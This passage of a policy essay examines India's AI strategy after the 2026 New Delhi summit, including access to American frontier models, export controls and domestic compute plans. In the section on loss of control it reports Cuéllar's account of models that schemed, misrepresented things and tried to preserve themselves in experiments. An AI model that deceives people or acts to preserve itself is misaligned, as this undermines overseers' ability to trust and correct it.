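The two differ more over risk. Modi opened with a flaw in current AI, saying that an app asked to draw someone writing with the left hand will probably show the right, because right-handed people dominate the training data. He then mentioned cyber security, disinformation, deepfakes, job losses and AI's energy use, and called for collective efforts to set standards. None of these appears in Chaudhuri's reported remarks. A prime minister's formal address can cover more topics than an analyst's comments to a reporter, so the omission proves little about what Chaudhuri believes. Still, the speech is the better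 source for the Indian case for taking AI's harms seriously.

Modi presented compute as something India was already providing, by pooling public and private resources and offering them cheaply to start-ups and researchers. Chaudhuri pointed out, as Modi had not, that the best chips were American and that Washington decided who could buy them. If AI for farmers runs on imported hardware, India's plans for using the technology depend on its relations with the United States, however good its own engineers and digital systems are.

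### Who gains from "impact"?

Critics on the left of the debate think the summits had become investment fairs. In *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, published by Tech Policy Press during the summit, Sinha (2026) argues that France and India both ran their meetings as trade events, mainly to attract private money. He says India reduced "democratisation" to better access to data and infrastructure for domestic companies, and left out rights, privacy and the question of who captures the value. He would have liked India to bring together middle powers that wanted to break the American and Chinese hold on AI.

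The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, made a similar argument a month before the summit. It feared that talk of access would mean "more compute, and everyone gets an LLM", while a few companies kept control of the models and the computers that run them. Indian start-ups would then be "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech companies". It cites the digital public infrastructure that Chaudhuri admires as evidence. India built an open payments protocol, but two apps, Google Pay and the Walmart-owned PhonePe, dominate its use. Automated welfare decisions have also shut some people out of benefits, with little accountability.

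AI Now complains that the early summits concentrated on a narrow range of future risks and gave voluntary promises too much credit, so it isn't asking for a return to Bletchley. It agrees with Chaudhuri that governments should attend to how AI affects people today, but disagrees with him about whether wider use of AI is enough to make people better off.

Chaudhuri could answer that investment and public benefit are compatible. A language model for farmers needs data centres that somebody has to pay for, and a farmer who gets a useful forecast benefits even if an American company owns the servers. He could also argue that the payments example supports him, because although foreign-owned apps may carry most of the traffic, they run on an Indian system under rules that Indian authorities can change.

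That answer works for payments because India controls the layer on which the companies compete. With the most capable AI models, however, Indian firms build on a layer that foreign companies control, and those companies can raise prices or withdraw a model. Chaudhuri's comments on export rules show that he sees this dependence, but he treats it as a problem between governments. He says less about what an Indian hospital or start-up should do when its supplier changes the terms, which is the part of the problem that AI Now cares about most.

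### Loss of control

Cuéllar was Chaudhuri's employer until that winter. His objection wasn't a reply to Chaudhuri, and he defends much of what India did. He thinks people with a great deal to gain from a technology won't join a conversation only about its dangers, so New Delhi's attention to crops and public services could help build a wider coalition for safety. But when Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India asked him which risk people still didn't take seriously enough, he chose loss of control.

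Cuéllar explained it by comparing AI to the corporation. People created companies to make decisions that no single person makes, and gained enormously from them, but companies have also caused environmental disasters that nobody exactly chose. A highly capable AI system might likewise act in ways its makers neither predicted nor wanted. He pointed to models that had already schemed and misrepresented things, and to some that had tried to preserve themselves in controlled experiments. He didn't want to slow development, but he wanted governments to be confident that every frontier model able to help with a serious cyber, chemical or biological attack had been tested before release, and said they did not yet have that confidence.

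This is hard to reconcile with leaving the discussion of superintelligence to others. The behaviour that worries Cuéllar has already appeared in current models, so prioritising present concerns over future ones is not a reason to dismiss it.

The most natural defence is a division of labour. India wasn't building the most powerful systems, and that October, analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) said India's more immediate concern was wider adoption and its consequences. Officials with limited time and few specialists might reasonably leave dangerous-capability tests to the countries where the developers are, and work on the failures Indian users will meet first.

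But a country that adopts foreign models on the scale Chaudhuri hopes for will also import their faults. If a model behaves deceptively, it will do so in Indian banks and government offices as well as in American laboratories, and the more useful it is there, the harder it will be to switch off. India would therefore have a strong interest in seeing safety test results before it deployed a model, and as one of the largest markets it would have some power to insist on them. In his remarks before the summit, Chaudhuri asked the Americans for chips but not for evidence that the models running on them were safe. He could have asked for both without giving up anything he said about farmers or innovation.

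## After New Delhi: investment and access to frontier models

The New Delhi summit produced a declaration, voluntary promises by AI companies and investment pledges. Chaudhuri has made the most use of the investment pledges. In an essay published three months after the summit, he put them at US$200 billion and cited them as one reason the American government should let Indians use the best American models.

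### What the summit produced

In the declaration, governments called for wider access to AI resources and for secure, trusted AI. Mishra (2026) points out in *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* that the declaration is not binding and has no means of enforcement. He counts 88 endorsers, including international organisations, slightly fewer than Carnegie India's researchers found. Rai (2026), a former Comptroller and Auditor General of India, takes a more favourable view in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, crediting the hosts with widening a debate about safety and frontier risks to include development.

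In the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, according to Bean in *Impact, Development, and Deployment*, the companies promised to share anonymised data on how people use AI, so that governments can see how it affects jobs and skills. They also promised to do more to evaluate their models in different languages and cultures. Both would be useful to India, but neither, as Bean describes them, is about testing for dangerous capabilities. Mishra reports complaints that the commitments do too little about child safety and national security.

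Vaishnaw told the summit that India had over $200 billion in announced infrastructure investments. Chaudhuri gives the same figure in a passage about American investment, just after noting that Microsoft and Google had put in over $30 billion in eight months. But Indian companies made some of the largest pledges. Reliance Industries said it would invest $110 billion over seven years, according to Rai, and Bean reports that the Adani group promised $100 billion for data centres by 2035. Although it isn't clear how much of either pledge is in Vaishnaw's total, the $30 billion is a better measure of what American companies have at stake in India than the $200 billion.

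India also moved closer to the United States on hardware supply. On the summit's last day, it signed Pax Silica, an American-led declaration mainly about semiconductors (Bhandari 2026, *India Signs the Pax Silica*). Chaudhuri's remarks to ANI during the summit were about public enthusiasm and over-regulation, so the May essay better shows what he thought India could do with its new position.

### The case for a corridor

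The essay was a response to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave it only to a few dozen organisations, which could use it to find and patch flaws before attackers did. All were American except Britain's AI Security Institute. India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called the challenge "unprecedented", and the Indian government was negotiating for access.

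The United States had no licensing rule for such models, but the White House had reportedly stopped Anthropic from sharing this one more widely. Chaudhuri expected export controllers to take up the matter eventually. He thought their main concern would be distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers.

Chaudhuri predicted that treaty allies such as Japan, Britain, Germany and Australia would get access to frontier models first. They already have procedures for receiving controlled American technology, which officials could adapt to AI models. India, which is not a treaty ally, had needed waivers for jet engines and drones. Getting them took years of effort by India's friends inside the American government and finally a push from the White House. Chaudhuri didn't want India to repeat that process for every new model. His Trusted AI Corridor would be a standing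 set of protocols that made it easier, and clearly legal, for American companies to serve Indian users, businesses and officials.

The proposal gives few other details. Chaudhuri leaves governments and companies to define the assurances, and says that India may have to adjust its own regulations to match. He doesn't say which regulations, so an American official who liked the idea would still not know what to ask India for. He also doesn't say whether the corridor would be mainly for a bank checking its software or for any developer who wants the latest model.

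His comparison with jet engines is also inexact. A company that sells access to a model over the internet keeps the model and can watch for misuse and close an account, so Washington takes a smaller risk than it does with an engine. But India takes a larger risk, because it could lose access to a model on the day of a dispute, whereas an engine it has bought will keep running for a while.

Chaudhuri makes a commercial and strategic case to the Americans. He argues that the more Indians build on American technology, the less likely they are to rely on China's. If Indians can't get the best models from companies that are expanding in India, he expects New Delhi to make market access harder and look elsewhere.

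He argues to Indians that the alternatives to American models are poor. He put comparable Chinese models seven to eighteen months behind, and thought it "bordering on reckless" to let a closed Chinese model loose on Indian systems when the two countries share a contested border. Engineers think they can make open-source Chinese models safe, strategists dislike them, and developers are "uninterested in the politics". India's sovereign models were improving but not yet good enough. That left American models, which Indian software reaches through the companies' own servers.

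### From chips to models

The list leaves out American open-source models, which Chaudhuri had helped to promote a year earlier. Nobody can withdraw a model that an Indian company already has on its own machines. In April 2025 he and Mohanty published the conclusions of a meeting between Indian and American officials, companies and experts on AI infrastructure. Participants wanted the two governments to issue a joint statement in favour of open-source models, and many thought export controls shouldn't apply to American ones. By May 2026 the only open models Chaudhuri discussed as alternatives were Chinese. American ones may have been too weak by then to matter, but he doesn't say so.

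Most of the 2025 text concerns chips. The diffusion rule capped India's imports at 50,000 graphics processors, and an executive from an American chip company said demand would soon exceed that. The limit for the newest chips was about 17,000. Participants at the meeting accepted that the United States had good reason to stop smuggling, but recommended that it set each country's cap according to population, use of AI and "friendliness" to the United States.

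This applies the reasoning behind the corridor to hardware: India deserves better terms because it is large, eager to use AI and friendly with Washington. It's hard to say how much of that was Chaudhuri's idea in 2025, since he and Mohanty were reporting what participants in a meeting had agreed. In April 2026, Mohanty became head of policy in India at Anthropic, which sells access to frontier models, according to Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*.

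### How much leverage India has

Chaudhuri ends the May essay with a warning that regulation "can be used as leverage" and that any party can withhold access. But that threat would fall on American AI companies, which already want to sell to India. The American government might stop them on national security grounds, and it won't necessarily change its mind because Google is having trouble with an Indian regulator. Chaudhuri presumably expects the companies to lobby on India's behalf, and they could. But if he is right that India has no good substitute for American AI, closing the market would hurt Indian businesses first.

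The summit had also sent the opposite signal. Mishra complains that India, after years of asserting sovereignty over its data, spent the week seeking money from the technology companies it had criticised. The government had published a working paper proposing that AI companies pay royalties for training on copyrighted Indian material. Then, on 1 February, its budget gave foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they used Indian data centres, as Rai notes. That offer leaves the government not well placed to threaten the companies.

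India may gain influence as construction goes ahead, though, because a company can cancel a pledge but can't move a finished data centre. There is some evidence that India's wishes already count. Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears* (2026) reports that in May 2026 officials were pressing for Anthropic's Claude models to run on servers in India when banks and telecom firms used them. By August the company offered this, according to Shinde's *Claude AI Gets India Data Residency* (2026). But Indian customers were asking for the same thing, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to agree whatever the government said. According to Lakshmi T, 5.8 per cent of Anthropic's customers in 2025 came from India, enough to be worth keeping but hardly enough for India to dictate terms. Hosting the models in India also doesn't protect Indian users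 from an American export order, because Anthropic has to obey American law wherever its models run.

Mishra wishes India had also used its influence on behalf of other countries. India signed an agreement with Brazil at the summit, but Brazil wants clearer legal obligations for large technology companies, while India regards these companies more as essential infrastructure. He thinks India missed a chance to build an alliance in the Global South.

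The same objection applies to the corridor, and Chaudhuri's earlier work strengthens it. In 2024 he wanted Kenyan technologists to work in Indian laboratories with cheap compute. In 2026 he asked for an arrangement between two governments. If India had to promise to keep American models from people who might misuse them, it might be less able to share them with Kenyans. He may have thought that India should secure its own access first.

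### What happened after May

India joined the Mythos programme two weeks after the essay appeared, without a corridor. On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) doesn't list the countries, but the Financial Times reported that India was among them, according to Outlook Business' *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and What Does India's Access Mean?* (2026). Japan, South Korea, Germany, France and Australia joined at the same time. Apart from Britain, the allies Chaudhuri expected to get access before India got it at the same time.

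He may still be partly right. The company chose organisations whose failure could affect very large numbers of people. A few Indian operators of critical systems could qualify without anyone else in the country getting access, but he wanted much broader access than that.

Most Indian users came closer to getting it when Anthropic released Fable 5, a model with the same underlying capabilities as its new Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards. Then, in mid-June, the American government barred foreign nationals from using either model, fearing that hostile users could get round the safeguards. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company switched both models off for everyone rather than sort its users by nationality. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Washington first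 restored access to Mythos for more than 100 American companies and agencies, then lifted the controls on 30 June.

The episode is the best evidence both that India needs an agreement, as Chaudhuri argues, and that an agreement might not help. Indian businesses had no warning and no recourse, but neither did British or Japanese ones, whose governments have the long-standing procedures that he wanted India to acquire. Chaudhuri could answer that nobody had yet adapted those procedures to AI models. Even so, a corridor would have protected Indians only if the American government had agreed in advance to limit its emergency powers, which is much more than he asked for.

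Indian officials took up the problem at a Pax Silica meeting in Washington later that month. Krishnan, of the IT ministry, told the South China Morning Post that the Americans had assured India that access "once it is provided, will not be cut off". Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, also quotes him as saying that the Americans were considering an internal review of models before release. If they do both, India may wait longer for a new model but can then rely on keeping access to it.

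The American side was vaguer in public. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, called the talks "very sensitive" and promised only a gradual release of Anthropic's models to trusted partners, according to ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026). The assurance therefore rests on an Indian official's account, but it is still the nearest thing to a corridor that the two governments are known to have discussed. In November India joined another American-led agreement, the San Francisco Declaration. Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes it as a pact on semiconductors, minerals, energy and manufacturing, and does not mention access to models.

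The idea has attracted some interest in Washington. In *Distillation Under TRUST*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, Thakker (2026) proposes a corridor for distillation so that the United States and India can offer other countries an alternative to Chinese open models. Chaudhuri had mentioned distillation only as something the Americans feared, but Thakker would make it part of the bargain. This gives Washington a clearer reason to take part than the prospect of uncooperative Indian regulators.

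Chinese models were also a better substitute than Chaudhuri had allowed, at least for ordinary commercial work. Lakshmi T reports that during the June shutdown the American start-up Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to DeepSeek, and Chinese open models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The best open models are still Chinese and some months behind the American frontier. Many businesses evidently accept that lag when they lose access to an American model, but an Indian power company worried about Chinese hackers has less freedom to do so.

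### Build, not buy

Konark Bhandari, who had written with Chaudhuri on iCET, drew a different conclusion from the same events. In *Build, Not Buy* (July 2026), he attacks the assumption that India will always be able to buy its compute abroad, run models that others have trained and add Indian applications on top. The diffusion rule showed that Washington might ration chips, and the June order showed that it might ration models. He thinks Mythos should have ended any expectation that the size of India's market would earn it special treatment. He doesn't name Chaudhuri, but that expectation is close to the centre of Chaudhuri's case.

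Bhandari criticizes the government's AI mission for buying its graphics processors, though it had assembled around 38,000 by late 2025, well above its target of 10,000. He prefers the examples of the semiconductor mission, which brought factories to India, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. ASML was a distant third in its market in the 1990s. It worked with partners for years on a technique that looked too expensive and speculative, and it is now the only company that can supply it.

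He suggests that India pursue advanced packaging, which means stacking and connecting chips so that data travels a shorter distance. Demand is growing, India could make some of the parts with older manufacturing processes, and American export controls mostly don't apply to it. If foreign AI companies came to depend on Indian packaging, India could bargain as a supplier as well as a customer. That would be stronger leverage than Chaudhuri's, because Washington would stand to lose something its own AI industry needed.

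The plan won't help an Indian hospital or bank any time soon. ASML's research consortium began in 1998, and hosting a packaging plant doesn't give a country a frontier model. Bhandari also stresses that India was excluded from Mythos in April but doesn't mention that it was reportedly admitted in June, which makes India's access look worse than it was.

He is more convincing when he says that India lacked the safety institutes and testing systems that might have earned it early access. The first foreign body to get Mythos was a government testing institute. This is awkward for Chaudhuri, whose 2024 design for an Indian centre included no testing team. Such a team would have cost far less than a chip industry, and might have done more to get India into the first group than any appeal to the size of its market.

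Chaudhuri and Bhandari disagree less about India's eventual goal than about what to do first. Chaudhuri presents reliance on American models as a necessity "until" Indian ones can replace them, and Bhandari's plan does not require India to refuse American models in the meantime. The government is pursuing both approaches. Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that it began work on a strategy for AI infrastructure under domestic control while it sought assurances from Washington.

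Others put the case for independence more strongly. Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam AI, warned in November that reliance on foreign models could make India a "digital colony", according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). He has an obvious interest in saying so, as Sarvam sells Indian models. At the summit, the company launched one with 105 billion parameters, the largest yet trained from scratch in India. Even Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation in New Delhi, had urged governments to pursue "a sovereign AI capability", though his government also wanted them to buy American technology.

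### Engines, roads and commodities

In December 2026 Chaudhuri seemed to care much less about who had the best model. He compared models to engines and asked ANI, "What is the point of the engine if you don't have the roads". He said India would have the roads, meaning the infrastructure and services that bring AI to farmers, teachers and companies. According to Webindia123, which carried the interview, he added that "at some level, models will be commoditised", whether they were Chinese, French or American.

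This is hard to reconcile with the May essay. Many sellers offer a commodity in much the same form, so a buyer refused by one can go to another. If models are becoming commodities, India has no obvious need for a special agreement to get them. In May Chaudhuri warned that without a corridor India would be "perennially reliant on second-best options", but in December he implied that the second-best engine would be enough if the roads were good.

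He hasn't explained how the two claims fit together, but he could reply that they concern different periods. The corridor would provide access during the months when the newest model is scarce, and AI would become a commodity after competitors catch up. In June Anthropic itself expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months. In November the Hindustan Times opinion article *Today’s AI infrastructure could be toast tomorrow* (2026) went further, arguing that AI was becoming cheap enough for customers to own and run it instead of renting it.

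The reply works well for computer security. If attackers will soon have a model that finds flaws in banking software, Indian banks need one first, and a year's delay could be very expensive. But most of the uses Chaudhuri talks about don't fit this argument. A farmer asking when to sow, for example, loses little if the model is a year old. Together, the two claims support limited access for the people who defend critical systems, much like the programme India has reportedly already joined, but not the general access to the most advanced models, "at any given time", that he asked for in May.

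A better defence of the wider corridor is that countries bargain over commodities all the time. Governments sign long contracts for oil and keep reserves of it, because a low price is no use when a supplier stops shipping. If India rules out Chinese models for sensitive work, nearly all its remaining suppliers are subject to US government authority, and competition among them would lower the price without making the supply any safer. An agreement with the United States would make it safer. So would a downloaded open model good enough to keep a hospital or a payments system running during the next shutdown, or a contract with a French supplier. Chaudhuri mentioned the French in December, but in May he had considered only American, Chinese and Indian models.
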